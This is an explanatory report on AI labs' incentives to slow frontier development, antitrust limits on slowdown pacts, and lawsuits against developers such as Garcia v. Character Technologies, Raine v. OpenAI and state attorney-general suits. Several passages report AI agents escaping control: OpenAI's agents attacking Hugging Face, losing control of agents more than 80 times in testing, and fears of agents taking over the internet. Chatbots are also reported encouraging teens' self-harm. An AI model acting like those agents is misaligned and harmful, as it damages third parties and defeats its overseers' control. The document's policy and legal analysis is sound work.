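A makes $20 billion more by racing, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both race and make $60 billion each, although they would make $100 billion each if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) applied the term to the leading developers. A promise to slow down would not help by itself, because each company would gain $20 billion by breaking it.

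Suppose each company agrees to forfeit $30 billion if inspectors catch it racing. If inspectors catch 90 percent of violations, the expected penalty is $27 billion, and both companies do better by keeping the agreement. If inspectors catch only half, the expected penalty is $15 billion, and both companies would break it. The forfeit would then have to exceed $40 billion to deter them.

Quick detection can partly replace a penalty. If the race has ten equal stages, A gains $2 billion for each stage in which it secretly races while B slows down. Once B finds out and starts racing too, A makes $4 billion less per stage than if both had kept slowing down. If B finds out after two stages, A gains $4 billion and then loses $32 billion. If B takes seven stages, A gains $14 billion and loses only $12 billion. The threat of retaliation also does little to deter A if a single stage could decide the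 whole race.

Greater danger can make an agreement easier to keep. If the chance of disaster were 40 percent with one company racing and 60 percent with both, racing alone would bring in $90 billion, less than the $100 billion from slowing down together. Each company would then want to slow down if it were sure the other had. Inspections would be enough to keep the agreement in place, without a penalty, but a company that expected its rival to race would still race.

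Anthropic wrote in an essay that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The company argued that pausing alone would mostly change which developer was in front. Felstead, a researcher on antitrust and AI policy, also recalls the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked every developer to pause the largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

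### What the companies proposed in 2026

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development (quoted in Willison, 2026). Signing did not commit anyone to slowing down. Semafor reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with the campaign and argued that a few institutions should not have superintelligence to themselves.

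On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for developers to improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Under his proposal, developers would keep training models but leave enough time to make them safe and for outsiders to check the work. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

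His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first on its own. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its training as well as its finished models. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree, with governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones.

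According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. OpenAI had already paused some training on its own after the July attack on Hugging Face, and it did so again eight days after Amodei's essay. On September 21 it called for international technical standards led by the United States, which would need other companies and governments to take part. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favorably to Amodei's proposals, which is much easier than delaying a product.

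At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. These measures could help outsiders verify a slowdown, but they would not set a pace for AI development.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's October prospectus distinguished between evaluators and limits on pace, as Amodei's essay had, and played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Investors who bought the shares therefore had little reason to expect Anthropic to slow down alone for long. Anthropic's fixed computing charges would also make it expensive to leave training equipment idle.

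In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI could take over its own development, and govern the pace of frontier work. Amodei reported that Anthropic had voluntarily started working with embedded evaluators and taken other first steps toward the framework. He still opposed stopping AI development, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

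Amodei also argues that one company's good safety practices can spread to others. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This could work for the use of evaluators, who cost little compared with a lost product launch. It is less likely to work for slowing down, because a rival can gain customers by continuing at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a developer trying to lead by example also encourages others to race, a tension that Amodei acknowledges.

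### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason," weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se," meaning companies cannot defend them by giving good reasons. These include price fixing and, usually, agreements to limit output.

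Suppose five developers agree to test whether new models can help with biological weapons and to publish the results, while each decides for itself what to release. They still compete on price, quality and speed, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. If they instead agree not to release a more capable model before next June, they limit what customers can buy. Felstead warns that a court could therefore treat a joint pause as illegal per se.

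Shared standards can also break competition law if they stop companies from doing better. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. A safety standard is easier to defend if any company is free to exceed it.

Felstead applies the law to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and tells the others, who pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

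- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little risk, because Section 1 requires an agreement.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product.
- If the companies formally promise each other to pause, they risk a finding that the agreement is illegal per se.

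Inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. In the two-company example, the contract for the $30 billion forfeit would be strong evidence of an agreement.

Even under the rule of reason, courts might not accept safety as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Developers could reply that the engineers banned price competition, while a pause on one dangerous capability would leave companies competing on price. Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic to AI developers because much of the danger falls on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general who can sue even if federal officials don't.

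### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that subscriptions will be less valuable as a result than they would have been under competition (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

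The subscribers say the agreement began to take shape with the July statement, and that Amodei's essay and the other leaders' same-day replies formed most of it. They accept that each company may slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, which competitors can generally do together without breaking antitrust law.

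Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Those statements may not prove an agreement, because rivals can support the same idea without agreeing to act on it. Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, which suggests he did not think a deal was in place. The subscribers would also have to show that the companies' conduct harmed them, and a slowdown that never happened would not have made their subscriptions worse.

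The case was less than three months old in early December. At that age, federal antitrust suits are usually well short of trial, and the companies can still ask the judge to dismiss them. Even if this one fails, it shows that executives can face a lawsuit within a week of discussing a slowdown in public.

### Does a slowdown need an antitrust waiver?

Amodei asked the US government to issue a narrow waiver so that developers could discuss safety and pace without officials present. The main argument for the waiver is that legal uncertainty can stop companies from cooperating even when a court would eventually side with them. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in July would exempt developers that share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). That exemption would not cover an agreement on release dates.

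Others think the companies can already do a lot together. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned arrangement, and they can register a joint research project to limit the damages they might owe to the actual loss. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose their own way to structure safety talks.

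The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts in November whether an agreement between developers to slow or coordinate releases for safety needed special protection. In the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber chose the contributors, so their answers do not measure opinion among antitrust experts in general.

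Regulators' guidance would help most with shared tests and warnings about threats, which are already fairly easy to defend. It would do less for a binding slowdown, because private plaintiffs could still sue. In March, Felstead (2026) argued in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that policymakers already had the tools to protect cooperation on safety. By June, he considered legislation the cleanest solution for a pause. If a law ordered every frontier developer to stop at a certain level of danger, companies could stop without conspiring because they would be obeying the law.

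An American waiver would not protect companies in Europe, and Constantin notes that Europe has no equivalent authority they could ask for one. European law exempts some agreements that benefit consumers, but companies generally have to judge for themselves whether theirs qualifies.

### Would a slowdown protect the leading companies?

Suppose two leading developers each spend $50 billion a year on training, mostly to keep up with each other. If both cut their spending in half, each would save $25 billion a year without losing customers to the other. They would have this reason to slow down even if AI were perfectly safe. If the two developers were Google and Anthropic, Google would gain from both companies' savings because it owns part of Anthropic.

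Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race between developers is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under a plan from the company that is winning. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* points out that Anthropic's earlier call for a pause came days after it confidentially filed to sell shares. The timing is reasonable grounds for suspicion, though a real slowdown could also have reduced the company's growth and lowered its share price.

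A defense of Anthropic's policies, archived by the newsletter The Code, replies that the company tries to slow the leaders while helping smaller competitors. If a limit applies only to the most capable models, other developers can catch up. The objection is stronger against rules that apply to everyone. A safety program costing $50 million a year would take about 0.07 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, but 10 percent for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

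### Developers in countries that do not join

Suppose American developers are 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and both have been advancing at the same rate. If the Americans slow to half speed and the Chinese do not, the lead lasts 24 months. In that time the Americans make the progress they would otherwise have made in 12, so they gain 12 extra months for safety work. If they slowed by a different amount, the extra time they gained before the Chinese caught up would still equal their original 12-month lead.

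The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies could also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. A developer can, for instance, train its own model on the answers of a rival's model. If weaker American models cut the Chinese pace by a quarter, the lead in the example would last 48 months and the Americans would gain 24 extra months instead of 12. But if Chinese developers could keep up their pace without American models, the Americans would gain only the original 12 months.

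Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting exports of AI technology to China while seeking a safety agreement with the country. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged the two governments to discuss the pace of AI at talks planned for September. Amodei later credited the White House with steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents to China. A hotline could help each government respond to an accident, but it would not let either check whether the other's developers had slowed down.

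## What can an AI developer, or its funder, be sued for today?

Developers that cannot agree to slow down might still take more care if they expected to pay for the harm they cause. In the United States, they would mostly pay under tort law, the state law that lets injured people sue for compensation. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), it already covers AI developers, because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. Courts have only begun to decide what that duty requires of companies that train general-purpose models, and most injury cases so far involve chatbots and vulnerable users.

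### What an injured user has to prove

Suppose a chatbot encourages a depressed 16-year-old to harm himself. He does so and survives, with $400,000 in medical bills and other losses. If his family sues the developer for negligence, they have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty is usually easy to show when a company's own conduct creates a physical danger. But courts have often refused to hold a defendant responsible for another person's self-harm unless it had custody of that person, as a hospital or prison does. The family would have to argue that the developer created the danger by releasing the chatbot.

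To prove a breach, plaintiffs must show that the developer did less than a reasonable company would have done. Suppose a filter that ends conversations about self-harm would cost $2 million a year and prevent ten injuries like this one, avoiding $4 million in losses. Leaving it out would probably be negligent under Learned Hand's test, because the filter would cost less than the losses it would prevent.

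Common practice in an industry is evidence of what is reasonable, but it is not conclusive. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case in which a court found that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly had none. Similarly, a developer could not defend a week of testing just by showing that its rivals also took a week. Falling below a voluntary standard that most rivals follow would count heavily against it.

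To prove causation, the family needs evidence that the filter would probably have prevented the injury, and that the injury was a foreseeable result of leaving it out. Chat logs help because they record exactly what the chatbot wrote, but they cannot show what the boy would have done without it. His illness or problems at school may also have contributed. Damage is clear because he was physically hurt. If a California jury found him 25 percent responsible, he would receive $300,000 instead of $400,000.

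Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm that a defective product causes. The family would first have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product, since these rules were developed for physical goods such as cars and chairs. They would then have to show that it was defective. In California, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits compared with a safer alternative. A product can also be defective if its maker failed to warn of a danger. The family would still have to prove causation and damage, but under the strictest versions of these rules they would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that other versions are close to negligence, and that states differ considerably.

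### Free speech, platform immunity and misuse

The First Amendment limits courts' power to make people pay damages for what they say. A developer can argue that its chatbot's answers are speech, which users have a right to receive. The family could reply that they are suing over the chatbot's design, not over anyone's ideas.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects websites from liability as publishers of information that someone else provided. For example, a social network is generally not liable for a user's false accusation against a neighbor. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer may count as at least part of their source. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, and the two politicians who wrote the law have said it does not cover such output. Developers can argue that a model draws on other people's writing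 and responds to a user's requests. The Supreme Court has not decided whether Section 230 covers chatbot answers.

A developer can also blame someone who misused its product. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, misuse by another person usually protects a company only if the company could not have foreseen it. Developers publish warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, so they would struggle to call those uses unforeseeable. But some courts have shielded gun makers from liability for foreseeable misuse because they thought such lawsuits would be bad policy or hard to manage.

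Courts are starting to see AI cases of this kind. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes two suits, one for each death, over whether ChatGPT contributed to a man killing his mother and himself. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended after his ex-girlfriend claimed that he had used ChatGPT to harass her, as Bloomberg Government reported in *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was a temporary measure to protect her, and the judge did not rule that OpenAI was liable.

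### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots imitate fictional characters, celebrities and others. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the startup behind the app, along with its two founders and Google. Her claims included negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices.

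In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed all of these claims to proceed and dismissed only a separate one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they would make a valid case. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app caused Sewell's death.

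She held that the defendants could owe Sewell a duty of care even though they had never had custody of him, because releasing the app created a foreseeable danger that they were in a position to control. On product liability, she held that Garcia could sue over the app's design, including its lack of age checks and the programming that made its chatbots seem human, but not over the ideas the chatbots expressed. A trial court might find it hard to separate the two, because a chatbot's design affects users mainly through its words.

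The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. Conway agreed that they could rely on their users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. The defendants had compared the output to video games and social media without explaining why words a model generates express anyone's ideas. A later court could still decide that the output is speech. Nobody raised Section 230 in these motions.

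In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle. Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide* (2026) reported that the terms were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or ask to reopen it. Because the case settled, the facts were never decided and no appeals court reviewed Conway's main rulings. Other judges can consider her reasoning but do not have to follow it.

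### When can a funder be liable?

Google supplied and funded Character Technologies. According to Garcia's complaint, the startup's founders had developed an earlier chatbot at Google, but Google refused to release it in 2021 because of the company's safety policies. The founders left to start Character Technologies. In 2023 Google agreed to provide the startup with cloud computing and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. A year later, Google made a $2.7 billion deal to license the startup's model and rehired the founders.

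Limited liability protects shareholders from a company's debts, but not from liability for harm they cause themselves. Conway let Garcia pursue Google in two ways that did not depend on its financial stake. One treated Google as the maker of a component. A component maker can be liable if its part is defective, or if it substantially helps to build the part into a product and doing so makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied the underlying model and the computing power to run it. Conway noted that only publishing similar technology would not have been enough.

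Garcia's other argument was that Google had aided and abetted the startup. She would have had to prove that Google actually knew about the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. She pointed to Google's research on the dangers of its earlier chatbot, and to cloud services it had tailored to the startup. The tailoring mattered because in 2023 the Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim against Twitter, where a terrorist group had used the same service as everyone else.

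Google told Law360 that it had not created, designed or managed any part of the app (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that Google might have believed someone had fixed the problems by the time the app came out. Evidence of that could have defeated the claim that Google knew the product was defective, but because of the settlement, no jury will decide that claim.

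A venture fund that only buys shares and votes for directors faces much less legal risk than Google did in this case. A supplier that helps design a developer's systems faces more, though selling ordinary chips or standard cloud services should rarely make a supplier liable. An investor could also be liable for running a dangerous activity itself. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent company is not liable under a federal pollution law merely for controlling a subsidiary, but is liable if it runs the subsidiary's polluting operations. By analogy, an investor that ordered a developer to skip a safety test might be liable for that order, but courts have not yet tested this analogy.

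The rules on aiding and abetting give funders a reason not to ask about a developer's safety problems. An investor that reads a developer's alarming test results and then provides tailored help is easier to sue than one that never asked to see them, because being carelessly unaware of a problem does not count as knowing about it.

Claimants can also ask a court to "pierce the corporate veil", which makes owners pay a company's debts. Under Florida's test, an owner must have dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and harmed the claimant by doing so. Owning all of a company's shares is not enough by itself, so an ordinary minority investor is unlikely to be held liable under this test. Garcia alleged that the founders had set up the startup to get around Google's safety rules. Conway gave her time to collect evidence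 on whether the Florida court had jurisdiction over the founders, but did not decide whether her theory was right.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. That August his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement from the family's lawyers, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Adam and helped him plan his death. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the parents claim negligence, strict product liability and wrongful death. They also allege that OpenAI used software to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. A jury that believed this would have good evidence that a safer design was practical.

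In their complaint, the Raines also allege that Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google, cutting safety testing to about a week. They claim that OpenAI wanted users to rely on the model emotionally because this would help the company dominate the market, and point out that its valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion.

Newspaper reports support the allegation that testing was rushed, but they do not show that more time would have saved Adam. The tests focused on dangers such as cyberattacks, so longer testing might not have revealed how the model would respond to a suicidal teenager over several months. The increase in OpenAI's valuation also doesn't prove that investors asked for an early launch.

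In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It wrote that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times. It also blamed his misuse of the product, which included breaking its rule that minors need a parent's permission. The misuse defense is weaker if OpenAI should have expected such use. The company claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and some of them were bound to be teenagers in distress who had not asked their parents for permission.

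In February 2026, a judge joined the Raines' case with 11 others in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused the cases until a new judge could take charge of them. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that by late July, about two dozen suits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to suicide or other self-harm, and lawyers expected at least 50. Microsoft also faced claims. The judge was still planning how to handle litigation that could last for years, and the Raines' allegations remained unproven.

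### Suits by state attorneys general

State attorneys general have opened a second line of attack on OpenAI. The table summarizes their suits in 2026.

| State | Filed | Main legal claims | What the state wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June 1 | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance | Penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, surrendered profits and a court order |
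| Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, in separate suits | October 14 | Violations of consumer protection law | Changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages |
| California | November 16 | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Changes to OpenAI's practices, penalties and surrendered profits |

Florida's complaint against OpenAI makes ten claims and also names Sam Altman personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The eight states that sued in October allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and misled them about its safety. Some of their demands go beyond chatbot warnings and parental controls and would restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI could show that the models were aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged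 ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused OpenAI of using children as "lab rats" in a race for users (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). OpenAI replied that it had strong protections for minors and would work with states on industry-wide rules. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general from both parties took part in a 2023 action against Meta.

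An attorney general acts for the state and often does not have to prove that a product injured a particular person. In a consumer protection case, it can be enough to show that the company was likely to mislead people about something important. This avoids the hardest question in the Raine case, whether the chatbot caused a death. An attorney general can also seek penalties unrelated to any victim's losses. The total depends heavily on whether a court counts each false statement as a violation or each person who saw it. At Florida's maximum of $10,000 per violation, 100,000 violations would cost OpenAI $1 billion. Much of this money may go to the government rather than to people who were hurt.

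California's suit concerns models that OpenAI was still testing, not a product it had sold. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the roughly two-and-a-half-day attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI reportedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face raised the alarm. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Two years earlier, Van der Merwe and colleagues had considered a similar hypothetical case, in which a computer worm escaped from a developer's tests, and thought the developer could plausibly be liable for negligence.

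California Attorney General Rob Bonta argued in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. He also wrote that OpenAI had put "growth and speed ahead of safety," as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). An email from an investor demanding faster development could help him persuade a judge, but he doesn't have to prove that motive. He mainly has to show that OpenAI misled the public or created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights such as public safety.

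OpenAI told the Associated Press that California's suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Similar problems at other companies might show that the danger is hard to control, but they would also make it easier to foresee.

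Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends. California courts ordered paint companies to help pay for removing lead paint from homes, and the companies settled for $305 million. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid award against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that the state had stretched nuisance law too far. Bonta is therefore suing in a relatively favorable state.

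His complaint also names the OpenAI Foundation, which could argue that it is not responsible for the company's conduct. But the foundation's safety committee can stop releases, so the state could try to show that the foundation itself was careless in overseeing the company.

### Duties to shareholders

Investors can sue a developer over their own losses. Federal securities law forbids a company from misleading buyers of its shares about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. This applies to OpenAI's private funding rounds as well as to public sales, though buyers usually have to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. But a company can be liable for an important false statement or omission in its public offering documents even if it made an honest mistake. If Anthropic had misstated its safety tests in those documents and its shares fell from $83 to $50 when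 the truth came out, someone who had bought 100 shares in the offering could claim up to $3,300.

A company can mislead investors by warning that a problem might occur when it already has. In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent, Alphabet, because the company reported in its filings that its risks had not changed in any important way after it discovered a privacy flaw in Google+. A developer could face a similar suit if it warned that agents might escape from a test when it knew some already had.

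Such suits can protect the public by revealing dangers to customers and regulators, who can then respond. But securities law does not require a company to remove a danger. If a developer accurately told investors that its next model had a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion in damage, it would have met its duty of disclosure, and securities law would not stop it from releasing the model.

Directors also have a duty to oversee the company. Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, they breach this duty if they make no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems, or knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. Bad judgment alone is not a breach, so most suits over this duty fail. But in 2019, Delaware's highest court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board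 allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety.

Boeing's shareholders brought a similar case after two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company. None of it went to the victims' families, who had to bring their own claims. Shareholders sue for breach of this duty on the company's behalf, so the company normally receives the money.

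The threat of such a suit gives an AI developer's directors a good reason to ask for regular safety reports, but less reason to delay a profitable model after reading them, unless releasing it would break the law. Directors may not knowingly have the company break the law, even if doing so would make shareholders richer. Safety legislation could therefore make these suits more useful to the public.

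### Unsettled questions about large-scale harm

By early December 2026, no American court had decided how tort law would apply to an AI accident that harmed thousands of people. One open question is whether developing a frontier model is an "abnormally dangerous" activity, like storing explosives in a town, which would make the developer strictly liable. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts could classify it that way but note that judges rarely add new activities to the category. Courts also tend not to apply the rule to objects that have left the owner's control, so it might fit a model that escaped during OpenAI's own tests better than an accident with a model OpenAI had sold.

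Courts may also limit which losses plaintiffs can recover. In 2019, California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income through a negligence claim if the leak had not injured anyone or damaged property. Under that rule, if a rogue model shut down the payments system for a week, a shop that lost $20,000 in sales might have no negligence claim, even if the developer admitted carelessness. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability only because the total would be enormous.

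If a terrorist used a model to help build a weapon, a court would have to decide whether the developer should have prevented it and whether the model had made a difference. The terrorist might have used several companies' models and received similar help from each. California's Supreme Court faced a comparable problem in 1980, when women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken could not tell which company had made it. The court allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share, but many other states have rejected that approach, and no court has applied it to AI models.

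## Why might lawsuits fail to deter a developer, and how could liability be strengthened?

The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer a financial reason to add a safeguard only if the developer expects to pay more in damages than the safeguard costs. Suppose a $300 million safeguard would prevent an accident that is otherwise certain to do $1 billion of harm. If the victims have a 50 percent chance of tracing the accident to the developer, and then a 40 percent chance of winning in court, the developer expects to pay $200 million and saves money by leaving the safeguard out. Legal scholars have proposed making such cases easier to win, raising the damages, or making shareholders and rival developers pay what the developer cannot.

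### When damages exceed the developer's assets

Trout tested whether developers could pay $20 billion, a figure he based on the limits of commercial insurance. The largest single policies he found, for airlines and nuclear plants, cover a few billion dollars, though some companies hold several policies. In mid-2025, he doubted that most AI startups could pay, because their value lay mainly in software and in staff who could leave for a rival. He was unsure about OpenAI because its investors might either put in more money or rush to sell. He thought xAI was more likely to be able to pay because it had Elon Musk's fortune behind it and a data center full of valuable chips.

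By December 2026, all the leading developers could probably pay. Anthropic's reserves would cover the bill many times over. OpenAI could use the money investors promised it in February, although $20 billion is about five months of losses at its second-quarter rate. xAI is now part of SpaceX, a listed company. Trout's doubts probably still apply to smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere, whose annual revenues he put at about $30 million and $100 million in 2025.

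A catastrophe could cost far more than $20 billion. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Anthropic could have covered the hurricane damage from its reserves after the IPO, but the pandemic cost more than 14 times the value of all the company's outstanding shares.

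Victims also have to compete with a bankrupt company's other creditors. Secured lenders, who have a claim on particular assets, are paid first, and the victims share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and owes $40 billion to secured lenders, $60 billion to suppliers and $140 billion to victims. After the secured lenders are paid, the remaining $60 billion covers 30 percent of the other $200 billion in debts, so the victims get $42 billion. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, point out that these rules give owners a reason to finance dangerous businesses with debt. AI developers have other reasons to borrow, but their chip loans could still leave less for victims.

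Trout was surprised to conclude that competition mattered more than developers' inability to pay, which Trout had once considered the industry's main problem. A company's leaders may care about their reputations or about being first, although the standard theory assumes that the company cares only about the money it has now. Trout also gives weight to founders' overconfidence. Lawsuits do little about this, because a founder who thinks an accident is impossible won't spend money to avoid being sued for it.

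The prospect of bankruptcy can even encourage a developer to take new risks. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes a developer that has caused a disaster and is waiting for a verdict it cannot afford. The developer will fail if it does nothing, but it might earn enough to survive by rushing out a dangerous, profitable model. A second disaster would cost it little because it was already about to lose everything.

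### Proving carelessness and causation

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts define carelessness too narrowly. When a driver hits a pedestrian, Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?*, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed to make the trip or drive such a large car. A developer that ran all the usual tests might similarly escape liability, even if nobody knew how to make the model safe and the reasonable choice was not to release it.

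Ramakrishnan thinks courts can ask the broader question. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behavior. Developers have argued instead that they took reasonable care. He makes a good case that the law allows such negligence claims, but a court judging a new model may have only the developer's own tests to consult, rather than the years of clinical trials available for a drug.

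Expert witnesses could also be hard to find. Kierans and colleagues note that outsiders know little about how developers test their models or manage risk. Many people who do understand these practices used to work at the companies and may still own shares in them. According to Ramakrishnan, independent evaluators depend on developers for access to models and have reason not to offend them.

Causation may also be hard to prove. If a developer skips a month of testing and its model later gives a woman harmful medical advice, nobody can tell from the model's inner workings whether the extra month would have prevented her injury. Weil considers this a serious obstacle.

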